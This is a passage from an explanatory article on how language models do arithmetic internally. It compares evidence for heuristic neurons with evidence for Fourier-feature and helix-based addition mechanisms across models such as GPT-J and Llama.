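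| Digit pattern | Certain digits in certain places | An addition neuron for results that end in 64 |
| Identical operands | Two equal numbers | The subtraction neuron that favours 0 |
| Multi-result | A small set of results, in division only | A division neuron for the results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Most types of heuristic come in many versions. Remainder heuristics, for example, cover eleven divisors between 2 and 15 and every possible remainder for each. The list leaves out 10 because having a remainder of 8 after division by 10 is the same as ending in 8, which counts as a digit pattern.

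The team assigned neurons to types with the overlap test described earlier. For an indirect heuristic, scores are based only on how strongly the neuron fires. For a direct heuristic, this is multiplied by the neuron's support for the right answer, so a neuron that fires on the right prompts but supports irrelevant numbers doesn't pass. For the range from 150 to 180, for example, at least 60 percent (2,530) of the 4,216 subtractions where the neuron contributes most to the answer must have a result in the range. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation match at least one heuristic.

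An overlap of 60 percent is weaker evidence for broad patterns than for narrow ones. If a neuron's activity had nothing to do with the range from 150 to 180, only about 9 percent of its top prompts would fall in that range by chance, so 60 percent would be strong evidence. But the list also includes "the second number is between 0 and 100," which covers 56 percent of all subtractions. A neuron unrelated to this pattern would come close to the threshold, and a slight preference for small numbers would push it past. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of which neurons implement which rule. They chose the 60 percent threshold by estimating by hand how many false and missed matches different thresholds would produce.

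One neuron can also match several heuristics. The addition neuron that favours 250 to 259 has three labels: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with a 5 in the tens place. All three approximate a simpler rule, results from 250 to 259, which isn't on the list of heuristics in exactly that form.

### What happens when the rules are removed?

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments because a label based on when a neuron fires doesn't prove that the model needs that neuron.

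In one experiment, researchers removed a whole heuristic at a time by setting all the neurons that matched it to zero. They then tested the model on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy on the first group fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. For most heuristics, it fell less on the second group. If the neurons had been matched to heuristics arbitrarily, accuracy should have fallen about equally on both.

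The model still got about two thirds of the affected prompts right, and the team gives two reasons for this. Some neurons don't fire on every prompt that fits their label, so removing them has no effect on the prompts they miss. The model also uses several heuristics on each prompt, and those that remain may be enough to produce the right answer.

To remove this redundancy, the other experiment chose which neurons to remove based on the prompt. For a prompt such as "226 - 68 =", the team identified all the heuristics that fit the two numbers and their result, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons at random from heuristics that did not fit the prompt. Removing the fitting neurons reduced accuracy much more than the control did in all four models, and the effect was stronger in the two Llama models than in Pythia-6.9B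 and GPT-J.

This is good evidence that the labels pick out neurons that help with the prompts, but weaker evidence that those neurons work independently. The neurons chosen for removal fire on the prompt and usually support its answer, while many neurons in the control probably barely fire on it, so setting them to zero changes little. A network that runs an organized algorithm, such as the Clock, would also fail if someone removed the neurons supporting the right answer. The control shows that removing just any important neurons would not do the same damage, but it doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from an organized procedure.

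### Why does the bag sometimes fail?

Llama3-8B still gets 16 percent of the multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered wrongly. To their surprise, the wrongly answered prompts had more matching heuristic neurons on average. This counts against the natural guess that a model that adds up votes from heuristics fails when too few of them apply.

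They then added up how much the matching neurons raised the logit of the right answer. The total was slightly higher for prompts the model answered correctly. Their explanation is that the bag contains enough rules for the difficult prompts, but the rules support the right answer too weakly. A neuron might fire for most even numbers but miss 226, or it might fire as expected but write a vector that hardly raises the logit of 158.

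This fits the expectation that a bag of heuristics fails where its cues are weak, but the difference was small and the sample was only 100 prompts. The comparison also leaves out the competing answers. A model goes wrong when another number gets more support than the right one, so it could answer 168 even when the right answer, 158, has plenty of support. If errors come from heuristics that support different answers, the wrong answers should often share a range or a last digit with the right one. Checking which wrong answers the model gives, and which neurons support them, would test the explanation more directly.

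### Does an algorithm come first in training?

To check whether a finished model's bag of heuristics had replaced an earlier method, Nikankin and colleagues examined published training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They looked at one every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint that did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The final heuristics appeared gradually during training. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average across checkpoints, neurons that already had their final role accounted for 79 percent of the contribution to performance from all heuristic neurons present at the time, so the heuristics that later disappeared contributed little. They also repeated the prompt-by-prompt removal at every checkpoint. Removing 25 neurons per layer that fit the prompt brought accuracy close to zero throughout training, while removing random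 heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They conclude on their project page that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

The choice of model limits this conclusion. Pythia-6.9B was the practical option because its checkpoints are public, but it gets only 30 percent of additions right at the end of training. Its training history is therefore weak evidence of how Llama3-8B came to get 97 percent right. Gradual growth doesn't favor heuristics over a clean algorithm either, since the Clock also formed gradually.

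### How far does the inference go?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums. The important neurons respond to patterns that cover hundreds or thousands of prompts, which is strong evidence against memorized sums, but the evidence against an algorithm is weaker.

The researchers acknowledge part of the problem. They defined the types by hand, so the labels reflect patterns that people easily recognize, and 9 percent of the important neurons fit none of them. Examining neurons one at a time may also miss a pattern that spans many neurons. The team searched for the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly, which reduces noise but could leave components that mainly cause errors unnoticed. In Pythia-6.9B, the successful subtractions are a small and possibly unusual sample. The use of whole-number tokens, mentioned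 earlier, is a further limit.

The labels also don't explain how the model computes what each neuron detects. The neuron in layer 24 fires when the result lies between 150 and 180, but the result is not in the prompt, so the model must already have estimated the difference between 226 and 68. Similarly, a neuron for results divisible by 8 needs information about the remainders of both numbers. Earlier layers might produce this information with more heuristics or with one method that serves many result neurons, and the study doesn't settle which.

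Simple neurons can together carry out an orderly algorithm, as they do in the Clock. Some researchers read the remainder neurons in language models as parts of a similar Fourier method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes another organization, with separate circuits for separate digit positions. (The title refers to these modules, not to clock arithmetic.) On this account, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be sensitive to the last digit, since all such results end in 4 or 9. A neuron that responds to results between 200 and 290 may be sensitive to the higher digits.

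On this reading, the neuron for 150 to 180 in the running example would help compute the hundreds and tens of 158, and the neuron for a second number ending in 8 would help compute the units. The evidence for this is slight so far. It comes from a small exploratory look at important neurons, which found patterns like those that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But it shows that the same neurons fit more than one account of how the model does arithmetic.

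### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

In their July preprint *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the heuristics are tied to the exact form of a prompt. If they were, the neurons behind "226 - 68 =" would be of little use when the same subtraction appears in a story about apples. They used three Llama models with roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and wrote each calculation in symbols, as a short word problem and as Python code. The models always had to give the answer as the next token, without written steps.

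Accuracy varied considerably with how the problem was written. Llama-3-8B got 75 percent of the multiplications right in symbols, 97 percent in code and 65 percent in word problems. The smallest model got 21 percent right in symbols and 73 percent in code. A model that applied one procedure whenever it recognized a multiplication should be more consistent, unless something goes wrong before the procedure starts.

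Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each form, using 100 correctly answered prompts per operation. They selected 2,000 candidates per layer with a fast approximation of patching, then patched these candidates properly and kept the top 200. For each operation in Llama-3-8B, between 733 and 803 neurons made the final list for all three forms. Three independent random lists, each containing 1.5 percent of the neurons, would have fewer than one neuron in common on average. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and declined further down the rankings.

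The team then tested how much the model's arithmetic depends on this core of shared neurons. When they replaced all other neurons in the later layers with their averages, the shared neurons were enough to restore nearly full performance on addition and subtraction, provided the lists contained about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. Removing only the shared neurons sharply reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The team left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

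The final experiment used pairs of numbers that a model could handle in one form but not in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, using only about 50 neurons per layer, and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. Division improved in about 90 percent of cases when the activity came from word problems, but the results with code were less consistent. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

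They conclude that the forms use the same circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. This is plausible, but the repair rate is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A neuron writes the same vector in every kind of prompt, so copying the activity of enough answer-producing neurons from a successful run is close to copying the answer itself. In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier can read the answer from the running state by layer 19, and many of the copied neurons are in later layers. The experiment shows that these neurons can put the right answer into the failed run, but not why they failed to do so on their own.

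The overlap between the lists is the better evidence against rules that work in only one prompt format. The neurons seem to respond to numbers and operations after other parts of the model have extracted them from the sentence or the code. We would expect this from either a set of general-purpose heuristics or a single procedure that carries over whole from one format to another.

The labels are less stable across the three forms than the neurons. On average, only 31 percent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B belonged to exactly the same families of heuristics in all three. This standard is strict because one extra label in one form counts as a mismatch. The rate was still far above chance. For addition, it was 54 percent, against 5 percent with shuffled labels. A looser measure, the share of labels that two forms have in common, averaged 75 percent. Only 594 of the 784 shared neurons for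 addition fitted any family at all. If a neuron counts as a range detector in code and also as a remainder detector in a word problem, the label may partly reflect which prompts researchers used to test it, and the neuron's role may be broader than any of its labels suggests.

### Removing rarely used weights

Another kind of evidence doesn't depend on labelled neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated the parts of a model's weights used for many inputs from those used for only a few. They then removed the rarely used parts and checked which abilities got worse.

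The method measures curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, some directions are very steep, because even a small change stops the model from reciting it correctly. These directions differ from passage to passage and hardly affect other text, so they are almost flat when averaged over a large body of text. Directions that many inputs use remain curved in the average. Removing the flat directions should therefore remove memorized text and preserve general abilities.

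Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, on about 20 million tokens. They edited three of its later feed-forward layers, keeping only the directions that contributed most to the total curvature. The effect varied widely from task to task:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
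| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit hurt arithmetic more than anything except recitation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep. Its only mistake was adding 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The wrong total has the right first and last digits, as we might expect if the model had lost one cue among several, but this is a single example.

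A comparison with another editing method suggests that the model had not memorized its sums. BalancedSubnet, which learns to suppress a given set of memorized passages, reduced exact recitation of similar passages from nearly 100 to 6 percent, about as far as the curvature edit did, but accuracy on GSM8K fell only to 61 percent. A model can therefore lose much of its memorized text and keep most of its arithmetic. The comparison is imperfect because BalancedSubnet was much less effective on memorized quotations outside its training set, leaving 60 percent intact.

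The results fit a bag of heuristics well, since a rule for answers between 150 and 180 is useful for only a small fraction of text. But Merullo and colleagues caution that the directions they removed might contain precise and sophisticated structure. This is plausible because they averaged the curvature over general text, in which sums are rare. Even a perfect algorithm for addition would rarely be used on such text, so its weights could have curvature as low as those of a narrow rule. Measuring curvature on arithmetic prompts alone would be more informative. Directions that belong to one general procedure should then have high curvature, because almost every sum would depend on them, while those behind narrow rules should still have fairly low curvature.

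## What is the evidence that language models add by one general method?

Nikankin and colleagues studied which prompts make individual neurons fire. Other researchers examined how a model encodes numbers such as 15 or 93 before it adds them, and found a regular code. Some of them conclude that language models add with a version of the Clock, the method of adding angles that small networks learn for modular addition.

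### Rough size and last digit

This account goes back to a 2024 paper by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older open model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7 percent of held-out sums right. Their running example is "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", which the model should continue with 108.

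The team converted the output of each attention and feed-forward block into logits for the number tokens. Some blocks raised the logits of all numbers around 108. Others raised the logits of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. The feed-forward block in layer 33, for example, gave even numbers higher logits. These logits form waves when plotted against the numbers. A wave with a period of 10 peaks at 98, 108 and 118. A wave with a period of 520 has only one peak, but it is so flat that its height at 107 is more than 99.99 percent of its height at 108. Long waves therefore give the rough size of the answer, and short waves give its remainders. In this example, the five strongest waves together were enough to single out 108.

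A model can store such a wave in two directions of its running state, which together encode a number as an angle on a circle with a fixed period. Researchers call this pair a *Fourier feature*. The strongest short periods in GPT-2-XL were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

To find out whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of its blocks. They treated periods above about 10 as long and the rest as short. The table shows how many sums the model still got right:

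| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward blocks mainly supply the rough size of the answer. The remainders come mostly from attention, but the feed-forward blocks must contribute too, because removing short waves from both does far more damage than removing them from attention alone. The model's mistakes fit this division. Without long waves in the feed-forward blocks, it was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

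All these filtering results come from the model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of sums. The evidence is thinner for models without this fine-tuning. GPT-J and Phi-2, open models given four solved examples in each prompt, had waves with similar periods in their logits. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 are closed, so the team could only look at their wrong answers. These were off by a multiple of 10 in 87 percent of cases for PaLM-2 and 100 percent for the two GPT models. We would expect this if the short-period waves work and the long-period ones sometimes fail, but also from a bag of heuristics with good rules for the last digit and poor ones for the tens.

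The model seems to get its code for numbers from pre-training on ordinary text, and fine-tuning on arithmetic can then build on that code. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it reached only 94.4 percent accuracy and had no Fourier features, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 54 percent from random weights, but 100 percent in all five runs when the team gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model and kept them fixed.

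### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the whole mechanism of addition in models that had received no extra training. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B had done much worse in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, but that study used larger numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark put a short instruction before each sum. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, whose neurons have a simpler form than Llama's.

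After GPT-J's first layer, the running states for different numbers showed waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The numbers below 100 also lay roughly along a straight line in order of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined both patterns in one formula:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine values in the brackets are the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of four circles. The researchers used linear regression to find C, a table of weights that turns these values into a running state of 4,096 numbers. With a single circle, the points would wind around the line like the steps of a spiral staircase. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data. They also chose a period of 100, partly because of a strong wave and partly because we count in tens.

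With this code, adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle and dropping full turns. For 15 + 93:

| Period | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Angle of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° |
| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° |

The last column gives the angles of 108, which are also the angles of 8 because all four periods divide 100. The linear term has to distinguish the two numbers. Some neurons may help, since Kantamneni and Tegmark often found a period of 200 in the outputs of late neurons, and a wave with that period can distinguish answers below 100 from those above.

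A formula can fit a model's states without capturing what the model uses, so the helix was tested by activation patching. In a sum such as 40 + 93, the state at the first number was replaced with the helix's nine-value approximation of the state for 15, and the test measured how much the logit of 108, the sum of 15 and 93, rose. Averaged over 100 pairs of prompts at the best layer, the helix raised the logit by 7.21, about 86 percent of the 8.34 rise produced by the model's real state for 15. Nine principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, raised it by 6.13. The helix's circles without the linear term raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09.

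The comparison with principal components is the most informative, because they are a strong baseline with the same number of dimensions. Overfitting is unlikely, because a helix fitted on 80 percent of the numbers also worked on the other 20 percent, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix's directions from the state at the number harmed addition about as much as deleting the entire state. The formula is less complete for other tasks, and principal components beat it on three of the five the researchers tried.

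The tests also cover only numbers below 100. In GPT-J, the straight line breaks off sharply at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model represents three-digit numbers in a separate space. We can therefore infer less from the helix about a sum such as 226 + 68.

### From two helices to one

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds in four stages. The model first represents each number as a helix at that number's position. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last position. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum, and the blocks of layers 19 to 27, with a few late heads, turn that helix into logits.

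Kantamneni and Tegmark found support for the copying stage by sorting attention heads by function. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 heads account for 84 percent of the combined effect of all the heads. Eleven of the 20 mainly pass on the helices of the two inputs, five write the helix of the sum late in the model, and four do some of both. Replacing the outputs of these 20 heads with the matching helices preserved almost 80 percent of their effect.

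At the last position, the helix of the sum has only nine values, but at some layers it reproduced the state's effect better than 27 principal components did. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks match this helix increasingly well from layer 14 to layer 18. Through layer 18, they mostly influence later blocks, and from layer 19 they increasingly act on the logits directly. We would expect this sequence if the model first builds the sum and then reads it out.

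The team also tested single neurons. When they kept only the most important 1 percent (4,587 neurons) and set the rest to their average values, GPT-J still answered 80 percent of the prompts correctly. They then modelled the input to each of these neurons as a mixture of linear terms and waves in the first number, the second number and the sum, using the same four periods. With the modelled inputs, the neurons performed about 75 percent as well as they did with their real inputs. The fitted models relied mainly on the two separate numbers before layer 19 and mainly on the sum afterwards. The formula is the same for every neuron, but its 27 constants are fitted separately for each one, so the fits are not yet a short description of the mechanism.

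Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helices of both numbers go into layers 14 to 18 and that the helix of the sum comes out. They hypothesize that the neurons in between add the angles using the trigonometric identities of the Clock, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. A variant of the Pizza might also turn two circles into one, and a stored table of all 100 pairs of last digits could too, if each entry pointed to the right place on the circle of 10. The study is therefore better evidence for a shared code for inputs and results than for any particular way of adding.

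A model that stored numbers only along a line could add them by adding their positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with a line that fitted GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). For answers up to 100, the result was closest to the right number in less than 20 percent of cases, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right. Tiny deviations from the line are enough to produce a neighbouring number. Circles with short periods would correct these errors, which is one reason a model might use them.

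When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 46 percent of cases and 10 too high in 28 percent. The low answers were not significantly more common when the units required a carry, as in 27 + 35, where forgetting the carry would give 52 instead of 62. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to the readout rather than to forgotten carries. GPT-J's logits have a strong period of 10, so 52 and 72 also get a lot of support when the answer is 62, and a slight general bias towards smaller numbers favours 52.

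If this is right, the errors come from one faulty step, as we would expect of an algorithm. But GPT-J gets almost a fifth of the sums wrong. A bag of heuristics with reliable rules for the last digit and weak rules for the size of the sum would make similar mistakes, so the errors don't show which method GPT-J uses.

In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix fits the inputs well but explains the state at the last position less well than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses a modified method, perhaps because its neurons multiply two signals. They also say that a model may combine the Clock with other methods. The roles of the components also differ between models. Feed-forward blocks do most of the addition in GPT-J, whereas attention supplied most of the remainders in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

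### How much does a regular code prove?

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from natural language. These systems ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and included models that are not transformers. They also included GloVe and FastText, older methods that assign each word a fixed list of numbers and do no arithmetic. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours.

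A wave in a network's number embeddings doesn't prove that the network can use it. Fu and colleagues trained several networks, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder after division by 2 or 10 from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit with the transformer's embeddings. The embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of network, had an even stronger wave at period 10, but the classifier did no better than chance with them.

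The paper proves that this can happen, and a small example adapted from the proof shows how. Suppose a system stores each number n from 0 to 999 as a single value:

e(n) = A · (n mod 2) + B · ⌊n/2⌋

The last term is half of n, rounded down. With A = 1 and B = 0.001, all even numbers get values between 0 and 0.5 and all odd numbers get values between 1 and 1.5, so a single cut separates them. With B = 10, the numbers 0 to 5 become 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and no single cut separates even from odd. But in both cases the average value for odd numbers is exactly 1 above the average for even numbers, and the wave with period 2 is equally strong. Whether a single cut works depends on how much the values vary for other reasons in the same direction.

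A model can learn the more useful kind of code from ordinary text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping each number as common as before, the waves remained but the remainders became unreadable. When they kept the sequence of numbers realistic but broke its link to the surrounding words, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. A transformer evidently learns something about the last digit from the contexts in which a number appears. Existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters scored almost perfectly for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

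By contrast, remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 were barely readable in the team's own models. Periods 2, 5 and 10 encode only information already in the last digit, so this code may be closer to a digit system than to a general ability to compute remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation is a helix of the same general kind, with periods 10, 100 and so on.

Training on addition can also produce the code, but apparently only when numbers take up several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums alone. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, so that each output token required addition modulo 1,000, the waves and readable remainders appeared under both training methods they tried. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the result depended on the training method and the random starting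 weights, and the remainders stayed unreadable. This is close to the comparison of tokenization schemes described earlier as missing, but the size of the numbers also changed.

All four members of the 2024 team also worked on this paper, which lists their earlier study and that of Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred too much from waves. The criticism applies to the presence of waves as evidence, but both studies also removed waves and measured how much worse the models performed. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise showed by patching that GPT-J uses its helix. None of these tests shows whether the models use the mechanism on kinds of prompt other than the one on which the researchers found it.

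### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B adds plain numbers from 1 to 100 with how it answers questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as "What month is six months after August?" For this question, the model adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, gets 14 and only then turns 14 into February. It does this even though earlier work had shown that language models place the months on a circle of 12, so it could find the answer by going halfway round.

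To locate the addition, the team searched the running state for small sets of directions, at most 16 out of 4,096, that each hold one piece of information. They tested each set by copying only its directions from one prompt to another and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, copying the month, day or hour alone worked in 93 to 99 percent of cases, and so did copying the offset alone (the "six" in "six months after"). Right after that block, copying the month alone mostly failed but copying the result worked, so the inputs had apparently merged. Plain sums showed a similar change at the same layer, although their two inputs were harder to separate, with success rates of 62 and 64 percent.

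The model did not represent the resulting month on a circle of 12 at the last token position until around layers 22 to 25. It had therefore combined its inputs before it represented the answer as a month.

If layer 18 holds an ordinary sum, the model should be able to use it in a different task. Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer February. Across the three cyclic tasks, these transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

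The transfer also worked in the other direction. When the team copied the model's internal state for the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6). On problems about months, it gave the predicted total in more than 60 percent of cases, if we include answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. (Sums of months never reach 100, so the copied state may contain no information about the hundreds.) Totals of 9 and 21 both stand for September, but the model answered 9 or 21 depending on which total was copied. The copying never made the model more likely to name a month.

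Many of Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on months questions come from failing to convert a correct sum into a month. With offsets of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 percent of the time when it fell in a later year. In 63 percent of the cases it got wrong, copying the result of its addition into a plain sum still produced the correct total. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for instance, it could reach 30 and then fail to convert it to June. The evidence that these errors come from a particular step is stronger than in GPT-J because the researchers could check the step before it.

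### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions holding the result. They chose a cut-off by eye that left 28 neurons for plain addition, or 0.2 percent of the block. The corresponding lists for months and weekdays had 16 and 15 neurons, all of them among the 28. The list for hours had 26, with one exception. The team set either these 28 neurons or all the others in the block to zero, and left the rest of the model intact:

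| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The last column is an unusually strict control. Removing 99.8 percent of the block's neurons did much less harm than removing these 28, so the damage doesn't simply come from disturbing an important layer. Removing the 28 also reduced accuracy on reworded questions, from 95 to 50 percent in one version of the weekday task.

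The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, the activity of a period-5 neuron rises and falls every five steps, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron in the group adds an arrow of varying length on that circle's plane, and only the combined arrow points roughly to the angle for the sum modulo 5. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, so the combined arrow for period 5 points to 2.

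These neurons also suggest how the addition might work. A neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the running state. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the offset. In neuron 8887, for instance, one reading responds when the hour is a multiple of 5 and the other when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The Clock needs products of this kind, with one factor from each number. This is more than Kantamneni and Tegmark could show, but it doesn't establish that the neurons follow the Clock's identities. Moreover, in plain sums, both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers.

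Only two neurons have period 2. Neuron 10297 fires when one number is even and the other odd, and neuron 1712 responds when both are even. Without these two neurons, some of the model's probability moves from the right answer to its neighbours, for example from February to January and March. Zhou and colleagues gave short waves the same role of separating numbers that the long waves leave almost tied.

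### Why reuse is stronger evidence than a good fit

A good geometric fit means that the formula resembles the model's states on the prompts the researchers chose. Fu and colleagues show that part of this resemblance can come from the training text alone. Patching also shows that the model uses the fitted information, but the mechanism might still be used for only one kind of prompt.

The transfer between tasks is a harder test, because it could easily have failed. There are only 144 combinations of a starting month and an offset from 1 to 12. Llama could have memorized them, or learned narrow rules such as "six months after a summer month is a winter month". In either case the months task would not have involved the number 14, and copying a state from "6 + 8 =" should not have produced February. It did, which is good evidence that the months task runs through the same intermediate result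 as plain addition. *Assign and Add*, discussed earlier, showed something similar in a small network, but that network's training had covered every kind of sum it was tested on, whereas nobody trained Llama specifically to treat August as 8.

The experiment makes it unlikely that the model has a separate set of rules for each task. But the shared part could still be a collection of narrow rules for adding numbers, which the model also uses for months and hours once it has converted them into numbers.

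The addition neurons come from one layer of one model, and Feucht and colleagues don't assume that others work the same way. The team tested only forward addition, not questions such as what month comes four months before July or how many months lie between two dates. The numbers were also small, with totals of no more than 200 for plain sums and 71 for hours. When the team copied weekday totals into plain sums, the answers were 4 higher than predicted, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

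Another experiment tested whether the circles control the answer directly. The team found the circles with plain sums, then used them to set a new total in the other tasks. For example, they changed the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6, which should make the model answer June instead of July. This worked on average, but only after they had made the circles ten times as large as the model's own, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model normally adds. Results also varied between prompts, and the intervention largely failed on "three months after January". The researchers suspect that these features alone may not fully override what later layers do.

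They also didn't investigate how the model gets from 14 to February, which may be a much less general step than the addition. Llama-3.1-8B did poorly when they asked it directly for a sum modulo 12, even when the totals were in the same range as in the months task.

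## Can many narrow neurons add up to a general algorithm?

The evidence on both sides comes from nearly the same model. Nikankin and colleagues found their heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B, and Feucht and colleagues found their 28 addition neurons in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. Nikankin's team concludes that the model has no robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Feucht's team concludes that it has a generic mechanism for addition. These conclusions are compatible if the same neurons can be both narrow rules and parts of a general procedure.

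Nikankin and colleagues call the earlier work on Fourier features a partial view of a mechanism that also involves many other features and heuristics. They make the stronger claim that an *unordered* combination of heuristics explains most of the model's accuracy. The disagreement is therefore about whether the heuristics have an order that shows up only when researchers look at several neurons together.

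A neuron might fire when the result leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would convert the vector it writes into logits, find that the logits are highest for 4, 9, 14 and so on, and label it a remainder heuristic. Feucht and colleagues would project the same vector onto the circle with period 5, where each step is 72 degrees, and find an arrow that points to 288 degrees, the angle for remainder 4. The two descriptions agree for this single neuron. If a neuron for remainder 1, whose arrow points to 72 degrees, fires just as strongly, the two arrows add up to one that points to 0 degrees. This is the angle for remainder 0, although neither neuron alone produces the highest logits for that remainder. The labels describe each neuron correctly but leave out this combined effect.

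### Working through 47 + 38

Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 using four rules about the result. One number is odd and the other even, so the result is odd. Their remainders when divided by 5 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the result is divisible by 5. Only numbers that end in 5 satisfy both rules. A rough estimate of 75 to 95 leaves 75, 85 and 95 as candidates. The remainders when divided by 20 are 7 and 18, which add up to 25, so the result leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 20. Of the three candidates, only 85 does.

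Forty-six such rules about the result would cover all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Nineteen of them place the sum in a range, which the tens digits are enough to determine. For example, any number in the forties plus any number in the thirties gives a sum between 70 and 88. The ranges run from 0–18 to 180–198, and each contains 19 numbers, so the remainder on division by 20 identifies a single number in the range. The other 27 rules are two for odd and even, five for remainders on division by 5 and 20 for remainders on division by 20.

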